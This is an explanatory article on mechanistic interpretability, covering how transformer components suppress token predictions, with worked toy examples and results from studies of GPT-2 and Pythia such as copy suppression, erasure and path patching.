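# Detecting Inhibitory Interactions Between Components of Neural Networks

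## What suppression inside a transformer means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Many of its parts raise the score of the token that the model ends up predicting. Others counteract them, as when an attention head lowers a token's score after earlier heads have raised it, or one internal unit keeps another inactive. Researchers call this suppression or inhibition, and study it within mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network carries out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

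Suppression is easy to miss. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attribution method that identifies only the components that help with a task will leave out those that hinder it, and so give an unfaithful account of the model. Suppression is also easy to misread, because components that oppose each other in quite different ways can have the same effect on the output.

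### The working parts

At every token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use, layer *l* updates the stream *z* like this:

*z*(*l*) = *z*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

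Here *a* is the output of the attention layer and *m* is the output of the MLP layer. All communication between layers goes through this stream. Layers only add to it, so information stays there until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that do this. Some neurons have output weights that point strongly against their input weights, so they read information from the stream and write its negative back.

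Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Each consists of several heads. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that much of this research uses, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the label L10H7 stands for head 7 of layer 10. A head has two separable halves. Its QK circuit compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point, and a softmax function turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to one. Its OV circuit determines what the head copies from wherever it attends. Written out, the head's output at position *i* is

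*h*(*i*) = Σ*ⱼ* *A*(*i*, *j*) · W_OV · *x*(*j*)

where *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j*, *A*(*i*, *j*) the attention weight and W_OV a fixed matrix. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add, which is why a researcher can isolate what a single head contributes.

Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies the stream by a set of input weights, passes the result through an activation function, and writes a fixed output vector scaled by the function's output. The usual activation functions return zero, or close to it, when the input is clearly negative, so other components can silence a neuron by pushing its input down far enough.

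Layer normalisation comes before each of these layers and again before the final output. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues note that every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and so on every component that has written to it.

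The last step produces the scores, which go by the name of logits. The model stores one output vector *u*(*t*) for each token *t* and takes its dot product with the normalised stream at the last position. Since that stream is a sum, so is the logit. Leaving fixed biases aside,

logit(*t*) = (1/σ) · Σ*c* *c* · *u*(*t*)

where *c* runs over the token's own encoding and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers at that position, and σ is the normalisation divisor. So long as σ stays constant, as McGrath and colleagues stress, the logits are linear in the layer outputs. A second softmax turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits carry information. For this reason McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before they measure anything.

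### Mary, John and the logit difference

Many results on suppression are based on one small task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader completes with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random places, objects and names. Each name was a single token, so an answer could be scored by looking at one token.

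According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. On this account the model reaches Mary by ruling out John, which makes the task a good place to look for suppression. In one test that supports this account, they inserted a middle sentence that mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), so that both names occurred twice, and John outscored Mary in 23% of cases. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

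Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John (*e* to the power 3.56). The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because a good deal of the probability goes to words other than the two names.

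*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model and reports an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the earlier 99.3%. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since the correct name can score higher than the other name but lower than some third word, though the prompts also differ.

The logit difference does not change when a component raises or lowers both names' logits equally. It also falls by the same amount whether a component lowers Mary's logit or raises John's, so a negative effect on the difference does not establish that the component writes against Mary. Establishing that requires examining the two logits separately.

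### Two kinds of suppression with the same result

A component's effect on a token is the token's score with the component intact minus its score with the component removed or replaced. If the effect is negative, the component suppresses the token, because the token scores higher without the component.

A small example network has two components, A and B, whose outputs sum to the logit of one token. In case 1, B adds 3 to the logit and A adds −2. In case 2, A adds nothing to the logit but reduces B's output to max(0, 3 − 2A). In both cases, A is active at strength 1, and removing it means setting it to zero.

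| | Case 1: A writes against the token | Case 2: A holds B down |
|---|---|---|
| A's own write to the logit | −2 | 0 |
| B's write, with A present | 3 | 1 |
| Logit, with A present | 1 | 1 |
| B's write, with A removed | 3 | 3 |
| Logit, with A removed | 3 | 3 |
| Total effect of A | −2 | −2 |
| Direct effect of A | −2 | 0 |

In case 1, a direct negative write, component A adds a vector that lowers the token's logit without changing the activity of other components. In case 2, upstream gating, A lowers the activity of another component, which then adds less to the logit. Removing A raises the logit from 1 to 3 in both cases, so measuring only the logit before and after removal can't distinguish them.

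Removing B, however, does distinguish the two cases. In case 1 the logit falls from 1 to −2, so B's effect is 3. In case 2 it falls from 1 to 0, so B's effect is 1, although B would contribute 3 without A. The total effects of A and B in case 2 are −2 and 1, which sum to −1 even though the logit is 1. Total effects are not shares of an output, so they do not generally sum to it. The direct effects do sum to the logit here, as −2 + 3 in case 1 and 0 + 1 in case 2.

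A direct negative write in a real transformer only requires an output vector at the last position whose dot product with *u*(*t*) is negative. Gating can happen in more ways. A component can write a vector that a later neuron reads with negative weights, which lowers the neuron's input. It can also write something that enters the query or key of a later head, so that the head attends elsewhere and copies something different. GPT-2 small uses both direct negative writes and gating on IOI. The heads that Wang and colleagues call Negative Name Mover Heads write against the name they attend to, while those they call S-Inhibition Heads steer other heads away from the repeated subject.

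The distinction classifies routes, and a single component may use both, because the output step and every later layer can read the vector that a head adds to the stream. Suppose that A in case 2 also wrote +1 to the logit. The logit would be 1 + 1 = 2 with A present and 3 with A removed. A's direct effect would be +1 and its total effect −1. A would promote the token directly but suppress it overall, so whether A is "a suppressor" would depend on which effect is meant.

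### Direct and total effects

Conflicts of sign like this one also arise in medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) retells a classic case about a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill raises the risk directly but lowers it indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which also raise the risk. Its total effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. Pearl considers the direct effect more useful for scientific explanation here because it does not vary with marital status and similar factors. The total effect of a component in a language model similarly depends on what the later components do on a given prompt.

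McGrath and colleagues apply these definitions to transformers. For the total effect, one replaces the component's output and recomputes everything after it. For the direct effect, one replaces the component's output but holds all the other internal variables at their original values. For the indirect effect, one keeps the component's original output and sets the later variables to the values they would have had after the replacement. In case 2, that means leaving A at 1 and setting B to 3, which gives a logit of 3 and an indirect effect of 1 − 3 = −2.

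In medicine, this kind of direct effect is hard to measure because it requires comparing the same patient with and without the treatment while everything else stays as it would be without it. Pearl discusses at length the assumptions needed to estimate it anyway. This problem does not arise in a network, because one can run the same prompt any number of times and read or overwrite any internal value.

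In a transformer, only a component at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next-token logits, because anything at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to get there. A head that operates at the second "John" can therefore have a large total effect on IOI and a direct effect of exactly zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues examined, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, and the last layers had almost only direct effects because few layers came after them.

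The two measures sometimes agree. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that continue ordered sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday. It reports the results of replacing a head's output with its output on other text, with a figure for this behaviour of 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect. The paper takes this as some evidence that the head does not work mainly through later components. This result is for one head, and the two measures can't be assumed to agree for others.

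Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on how one treats the normalisation divisor σ. A component that writes nothing towards or against any token can still enlarge the final vector, which raises σ and shrinks every logit difference. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) holds σ constant when measuring the direct effect, so this route counts only towards the total effect. The two effects did not differ significantly for randomly chosen neurons, but for the neurons the paper calls entropy neurons, the direct effect was in some cases a small fraction of the total.

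The order of subtraction often causes confusion when comparing papers. McGrath and colleagues subtract the original output from the altered one, so a layer that promotes the token has a negative total effect. Their other measure, which projects a layer's output onto the token's logit, is positive for the same layer. Comparing signs between papers, or between equations, therefore requires checking the order of subtraction. The value that replaces the removed output also affects the sign, and the toy example's zero is only one possible choice.

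### Linear attribution and the sign of an edge

Linear attribution splits an output into a sum of signed contributions while holding the nonlinear parts of the computation at their observed values. The logit formula above is the simplest example. With σ fixed at its observed value, each component has a contribution, and a negative contribution is a direct negative write.

One can push the same idea further back into the model. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice. The first run records where every head attends. The second run uses the recorded attention weights in place of fresh ones, and in a model with attention layers only, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to full language models. They froze the attention patterns and the normalisation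 divisors, and they replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the MLP outputs with features that are mostly inactive on any given token. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* then has the value

edge(*s* → *t*) = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

and the input to *t*, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

In case 2, the method's result depends on where it is applied. Decomposing the logit gives +1 from B and 0 from A, which doesn't show the suppression. Decomposing the input to B gives +3 from a constant and −2 from A, so the suppression appears as a negative edge. Attribution can therefore find gating if it traces the inputs of intermediate components, but will miss it if it stops at the output.

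An attribution graph can show gating only when the gating passes through something the method has not frozen. If A suppresses B by redirecting B's attention, the frozen attention pattern absorbs the whole effect, and no edge from A shows it. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit suppress in this way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs account for the information heads move between positions, but not for why the heads attend where they do.

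### Excitation and inhibition as borrowed words

The term "inhibition" comes from neuroscience, where an excitatory connection makes the receiving cell more likely to fire and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. Interpretability researchers borrowed these terms and some of the methods. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested artificial neurons in InceptionV1, an image classification network, using techniques they credit to visual neuroscience, such as measuring how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus rotates. A positive weight between two neurons means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires, and a negative weight means that the earlier neuron inhibits the later one.

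The signs of the weights matched what the neurons detect. Neurons that detect a curve in a particular orientation receive positive weights from simpler detectors of similar curves, and negative weights from detectors of curves that bend the opposite way. In later layers, the network has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. Over several layers, each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast, and the network then combines the two into neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way.

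Inhibition between hidden neurons, as in these examples, is gating in the sense of case 2. A negative weight lowers the activity of a later neuron, and any effect on the final classification comes through that neuron. Weights are harder to interpret in a transformer because no single set of weights connects one component to the next. Each component writes into a stream that all later layers read. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a distant later one and call the result virtual weights. The sign of a virtual weight shows the direction an influence would have, but whether the influence reaches the later component depends on the earlier component's activity, on attention when the two are at different positions, and on normalisation.

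### Methods for finding suppression

Direct logit attribution computes a component's direct effect on the logits from its output vector. Ablation replaces a component's output with a baseline value and measures what changes. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different prompt. Path patching limits the replacement to a chosen path between components. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many patches at once. Attribution graphs show the signed linear contributions between features on a single prompt.

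## Direct logit attribution and negative writes

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into one signed share per component. The residual stream at the last position is a sum of component outputs, so if the normalisation divisor σ keeps the value it took on that prompt, component *c* contributes

DLA(*c*, *t*) = *c* · *u*(*t*) / σ

to the logit of token *t*. A negative value is a direct negative write.

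Suppose σ is 20 and a head's output has a dot product of −40 with *u*(Mary) and −10 with *u*(John). The head lowers Mary's logit by 2 and John's by 0.5, so it lowers the logit difference by 1.5. But if it also lowers the average logit over the vocabulary by 2, it doesn't suppress Mary relative to the average token, and the 1.5 drop comes from raising John's logit relative to that average. It therefore makes sense to subtract the vocabulary average before interpreting the sign of a contribution.

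A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further. The part that comes from position *j* is

*A*(*i*, *j*) · (W_OV · *x*(*j*)) · *u*(*t*) / σ

Because attention weights are never negative, the sign of this term depends only on the OV circuit and the content at position *j*, while the attention weight scales its size. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output weights with *u*(*t*), again divided by σ.

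Direct logit attribution needs one ordinary run of the model and no intervention. It implicitly scores each component against a baseline of writing nothing, so a head that writes the same vector on every prompt still receives a score for that vector.

### The heads that write against Mary

Wang and colleagues used a related technique to find the suppressing heads in the IOI circuit. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits. Only a few heads had a large effect. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and the team named these the Name Mover Heads. Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it, so in the intact model these two heads lower the correct name's logit relative to the incorrect name's.

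"Interpretability in the Wild" measures what each head writes by taking the dot product of its output with the output vectors of the two names. In the Name Mover Heads, more attention to a name went with a higher score for that name, with a correlation above 0.81. The Negative Name Mover Heads attend in the same way but write in the opposite direction. The scores omit the layer-norm scale σ because attempts to include it were complicated and gave similar results. Since σ is positive, omitting it cannot change a score's sign on any one prompt, but it can distort comparisons between prompts.

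Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads write regardless of where they attend. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits, as if the head attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of names that rank in the top five of the resulting logits. It exceeded 95% for the Name Mover Heads, against less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the two negative heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge", since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

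### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary text and concluded that its behaviour on IOI is one instance of a general mechanism, copy suppression. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that earlier appearance, and its output lowers the token's logit. For the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love", L10H7 attends to the first one and lowers the logit for "love", and "war" gains probability. In IOI, the token that earlier heads copy from the context is the correct answer, so the same mechanism lowers the correct logit, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

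*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* sampled from the 5% of text completions that L10H7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's reduction in the model's loss. In 80% of the samples, a token from the context met three conditions, one for each step of copy suppression: it was among the model's ten strongest predictions at the head's input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

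The weights support the same account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. The tokens that the head suppressed least were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". To test the QK circuit, they used a token's output vector as the query, as though the model were predicting only that token. In 95.72% of cases, the head's highest attention score went to the same token in the context. The match was much weaker when they used input representations for both the query and the key. This is evidence against the head simply attending to similar tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both its input and output vectors.

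Their headline figure is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what L10H7 does. To measure this, they removed everything from the head's output except the proposed mechanism:

1. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's write that lies along that token's own output vector, and only if it was negative.
2. They kept these writes only for the 5% of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with average values.
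3. They measured how far the model's output distribution then moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. They divided this by the divergence that results from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean.

The explained share is one minus that ratio, averaged over a sample of web text. Step 1 alone gives 81.1% and step 2 alone gives 95.2%.

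The figure depends on the metric. It is 82% with the average change in loss instead of the KL divergence, and 45% with the absolute change in loss on each token, which prevents gains and losses from cancelling. The test is also not very specific, because the same procedure recovers more than half of the divergence for many other late heads, although L10H7 scores highest. The attention half of the account is weaker. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the predicted tokens' output vectors in the stream, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related word forms and fitting two extra parameters per token raised this to 61%. Something else in the stream, which they could not identify, also directs the head's attention.

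It isn't settled why such heads form. L10H7 increases the entropy of the model's predictions, while most heads reduce it, and removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the hedging idea. But McDougall and colleagues consider it equally possible that the head formed to counter naive copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a by-product. They also found that L10H7 helps on average but hurts the prediction on nearly as many tokens as it helps. Copy suppression also contributes to self-repair, because the head suppresses a token less once ablation has removed the components that predicted it.

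### Reading the sign from the weights

The L10H7 result relies on a table with one column for each attended token and one row for each output token. Each entry is the amount the head adds to the row token's logit when it attends to the column token. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token changes that token's own logit, and they are mostly positive for a copying head and mostly negative for a suppressing head.

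Elhage and colleagues proposed summarising this table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a weighted mixture of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises its own logits, and if it is negative, attending to the mixture lowers them. The table is not symmetric, so some eigenvalues are complex, and for those the sign of the real part matters. A common summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative.

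The eigenvalues of any square matrix sum to the same number as its diagonal entries, so a strongly negative summary means that the head lowers the logits of attended tokens on average. It does not guarantee this for every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a head with the table

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit added to token 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Logit added to token 2 | 2 | 1 |

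Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the summary is −1, the most suppressing value possible. Yet attending to token 2 raises token 2's own logit by 1. McDougall and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the diagonal entries individually. Both tests describe what a head would do if it attended to a token, not whether it does so on real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore checked cases in web text where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these cases, close to the figure from the weights.

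Neurons allow a simpler version of the test, because each neuron writes in one fixed direction. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output weights by the output vectors of all tokens, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token per unit of activation. Most neurons affect all tokens slightly. Some strongly affect a small group of tokens and have almost no effect on the rest, so the distribution of their effects has high kurtosis, meaning heavy tails. The neuron promotes the group if the tail is on the positive side, and Gurnee and colleagues call it a suppression neuron if the tail is on the negative side. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket, and another lowers those of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years.

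The test gave the same pattern in five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. Neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, then suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the last layers. Five models from Pythia, a separate family of open models, showed much the same pattern at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models do not share one matrix between inputs and outputs, as GPT-2 does, so the pattern is not an artefact of that sharing.

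Suppression neurons are active much more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model combining several rough estimates, some positive and some negative, into a better calibrated one. Under this interpretation, the negative write weakens a prediction that is often correct, much as L10H7 does on IOI.

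In newer models, the negative end of these token lists has been harder to interpret. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) used the same kind of analysis on Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the model handles negation by promoting words that fit the negated meaning or by suppressing the negated word. It found that the model does both, but suppresses less often. The tokens that internal features promoted most were clearly related to the concept, but the tokens they lowered most were mostly uninterpretable. A long list of lowered tokens is therefore weak evidence that a feature's function is to suppress something.

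*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that late layers work against the correct answer when models count the characters in a word. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream after each layer to track how the prediction develops. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads accounted for about 9% of suppressed probability mass, the final MLP for 8% and the MLP before it for 4%. This measure rises when the correct answer loses probability or when wrong answers gain it, so the figures show where the answer gets worse but don't establish that these layers write against the correct number.

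### Copying before suppression

Suppression that helps a task can also appear at a definite point in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied IOI in Pythia models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers released 154 checkpoints from training. Early in training, all three models temporarily preferred the repeated name, John, to the correct one. At the lowest point, they gave the correct name the higher logit in only 32%, 29% and 36% of cases. Over the same period, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling.

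Dahiya and Blondin used mean ablation to find the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished models. They replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average over prompts built from the same sentence template, and picked the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This test could also pick a head that promotes Mary, so they checked the chosen heads separately by measuring how strongly each attends to the second mention of the repeated name and projecting its output onto that name's output vector. They then followed the same heads back to the low point.

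| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to the second mention, low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to the second mention, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Projection on the repeated name, low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Projection on the repeated name, end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Fall in logit difference when replaced, end of training | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

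At the end of training, all three heads attend to the repeated name and write against it. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the wrong answer and so help with the task. The 1B head has the largest projection but the smallest effect when ablated. The two measurements can differ because a projection compares the head's write to one name with writing nothing, while the ablation replaces the head's output with its average, lets later layers respond, and measures the change in the logit difference between two names.

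Different heads cause the early preference. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose replacement helped the correct name, then measured their combined effect on prompts with new names and templates. Replacing these heads' outputs at the low point with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models. To check that the heads copy a name, the researchers substituted another name only in the information the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substitute.

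So harmful copying was already in place when the future suppressing head was almost inactive. In a second 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, a set of copying heads was reliably harmful by step 1,800, while a set of suppressing heads was not reliably helpful until step 6,000. Inserting the suppressing head's final weights into the model at its low point closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap to the final logit difference. Doing the same with eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 still left the model below chance in the two sizes tested, so the early head is not just a weak version of the later one.

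Dahiya and Blondin don't explain why training produces copying first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, but testing that would require changing the training. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed a similar order, with a different suppressing head in each. Dahiya and Blondin describe copying followed by suppression in detail only for the three Pythia models.

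### When a negative score is only erasure

A component can receive a negative score without opposing the token in any useful sense. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. Models have far more components than the residual stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce. One way to free space is erasure, in which an early component writes a vector, later components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative.

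To track this, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output *b* remains in the stream *a* at each later point, using the projection ratio

PR(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / |*b*|²

This ratio is 1 if *b* is fully present and 0 if nothing of it remains along its direction. For head L0H2, in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 from the point where the head writes until the end of the second layer, then dropped close to 0 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed a median of 90.7% of its output across prompts.

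The six heads' outputs could have opposed L0H2's output by coincidence, so the researchers tested whether the removal depends on L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' value input, which determines what a head copies, and changed nothing else. The share of L0H2's output remaining after the heads' layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the heads were responding to it.

Direct logit attribution scores the writing head and the erasing heads separately. Suppose L0H2 writes a vector that adds 2 to some token's logit, and later heads write −0.9 times the same vector. L0H2 scores +2 and the erasing heads score −1.8, which looks like a sharp disagreement about the token, although together they add only 0.2. The scores and their sum are arithmetically correct, but interpreting either score alone is misleading, because the erasing heads would remove the vector whatever tokens it favoured.

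Janiak and colleagues checked for this erasure on 30 samples of training text. At every position, they scored L0H2 and the erasing heads by their contributions to the difference between the logits of the model's top two predictions. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

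They then built prompts designed to mislead direct logit attribution. L0H2's output happens to point towards the tokens "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore, so for each token they wrote a prompt on which the model predicts it. The first was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom", ahead of "top" by a logit difference of 1.07. According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 favours "bottom". But when they replaced L0H2's input with 300 unrelated pieces of text, its score for "bottom" over "top" stayed the same, while the same replacement drastically changed the scores of the other top-scoring heads. L0H2 was adding nearly the same vector whatever the input.

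This last test alone would not prove erasure, because a head that adds a constant bias towards "bottom" would also pass it, even if nothing removed the bias afterwards. The projection ratios show that most of the vector never reaches the output.

L10H7 also responds to what earlier components write, so dependence on an earlier component does not by itself distinguish erasure from suppression. A better test is whether the negative score depends on context, since copy suppression lowers whichever token the context leads the model to predict, while L0H2's score for "bottom" appears in any context. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend testing on varied prompts with different correct answers, where spurious scores tend to cancel, and adding activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that the error can occur but not how common it is.

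### Effects that pass through later components

Direct logit attribution leaves out every effect that passes through a later component, including all gating. When gating prevents a write, the decomposition has no negative term for it, because the write never happened. In the IOI circuit, the method assigns the Name Mover Heads a large contribution to the Mary logit but doesn't show that the S-Inhibition Heads steered the Name Mover Heads' attention to Mary.

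Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium, number 3594 in layer 4, that works in a similar way. Many heads attend mostly to the first token when they have nothing to contribute, and the vector they copy from it is usually very small. In the median head, it was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the first token means less to everything else. When the neuron is active, head L5H0 attends more to the first token and its output shrinks. The neuron's direct score can't show this, and neither can the head's score, which would simply be small. Gurnee and colleagues detected the effect by deleting the neuron's contribution from the head's input and recomputing the head's attention.

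Freezing σ hides another route, which entropy neurons use. Gurnee and colleagues found an entropy neuron in the last layer of the same model.

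## Path patching and upstream suppression

One can detect gating by changing what a single later component receives from an earlier one and checking whether the model's prediction changes. Wang and colleagues introduced this technique, called path patching, in their study of indirect object identification (IOI), and used it to find the S-Inhibition Heads.

### The algorithm

Path patching needs a sender, a receiver and two prompts. In the IOI study the clean prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence. The corrupted prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name repeats (a different corrupted prompt can give a different result). The sender is an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues then run the model four times:

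1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values. Store the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receiver's input with the stored one, and let everything after it recompute.

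The effect of the route is the logit difference in run 2 minus the logit difference in run 4, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Run 3 holds the other heads fixed so that the sender can't affect the receiver through them.

Run 3 does not hold the MLP layers fixed, so an effect that passes from the sender through an MLP neuron to the receiver still counts as part of the direct route. "Direct" is therefore looser here than in direct logit attribution, which also leaves out paths through MLPs.

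*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extends path patching from one sender and one receiver to any set of routes. A researcher first rewrites the network so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. They then pick the routes they think matter, feed the corrupted prompt into all the others, and measure how much the output changes. If they picked the right routes, the output should hardly change. The paper's first account of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences explained 28.2% of the behaviour on this measure, and adding routes raised the figure to 73.5%.

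### Separating the two cases

The toy example from the opening section has two routes from A to the logit, one straight and one through B. Give each route its own copy of A, with *a*₁ on the straight route and *a*₂ as the copy that B reads. Then

case 1: logit = 3 − 2*a*₁

case 2: logit = max(0, 3 − 2*a*₂)

Both copies normally equal 1. Setting them to zero one at a time gives different results in the two cases.

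| | Case 1: A writes against the token | Case 2: A holds B down |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, nothing patched | 1 | 1 |
| Logit, straight route patched | 3 | 1 |
| Logit, route through B patched | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of the straight route | −2 | 0 |
| Effect of the route through B | 0 | −2 |

In the variant of case 2 where A also writes +1 to the logit, patching each path separately gives an effect of +1 for the direct path and −2 for the path through B.

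This separation works only if the researcher holds B fixed while patching the straight route. If B is an MLP neuron and the researcher lets MLPs recompute, as in the IOI study, B rises to 3 during run 3 and the measured effect of the straight route in case 2 is −2, so the gating looks like a direct negative write. Holding the MLPs fixed as well avoids this mistake.

The effects of separate routes also do not always add up. Suppose A inhibits B both directly and through a third component, so that the logit is max(0, 3 − 3*a*₂ − 3*a*₃). Either route is enough to silence B, so patching only one leaves the logit at 0, while patching both raises it to 3. Testing the routes one at a time would therefore find no effect, even though A's total effect is −3.

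### The S-Inhibition Heads

Wang and colleagues first found the Name Mover Heads by patching direct paths to the logits, then patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Mover Heads' queries. Patching the paths from four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, significantly reduced the logit difference, although none of the four had stood out for writing to the logits directly.

The Name Mover Heads normally give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Patching the paths from all four S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads' queries at once raised attention to the first "John" and lowered attention to "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John" (average weight 0.51). So they pick up information at the repeated name and pass on a signal that reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to its first mention.

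That something has two parts. One is the identity of the repeated name (the token signal), and the other is the position of its first mention (the position signal). To measure them, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one signal or both differed from the original, and copied the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The resulting logit differences were:

| | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
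|---|---|---|
| Token signal unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it originally preferred Mary. The position signal matters more. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where each signal is +1 when unchanged and −1 when inverted, and the token signal is 0 when random. These figures come from replacing the heads' whole output, so they include effects through every route, not only through the Name Mover Heads' queries.

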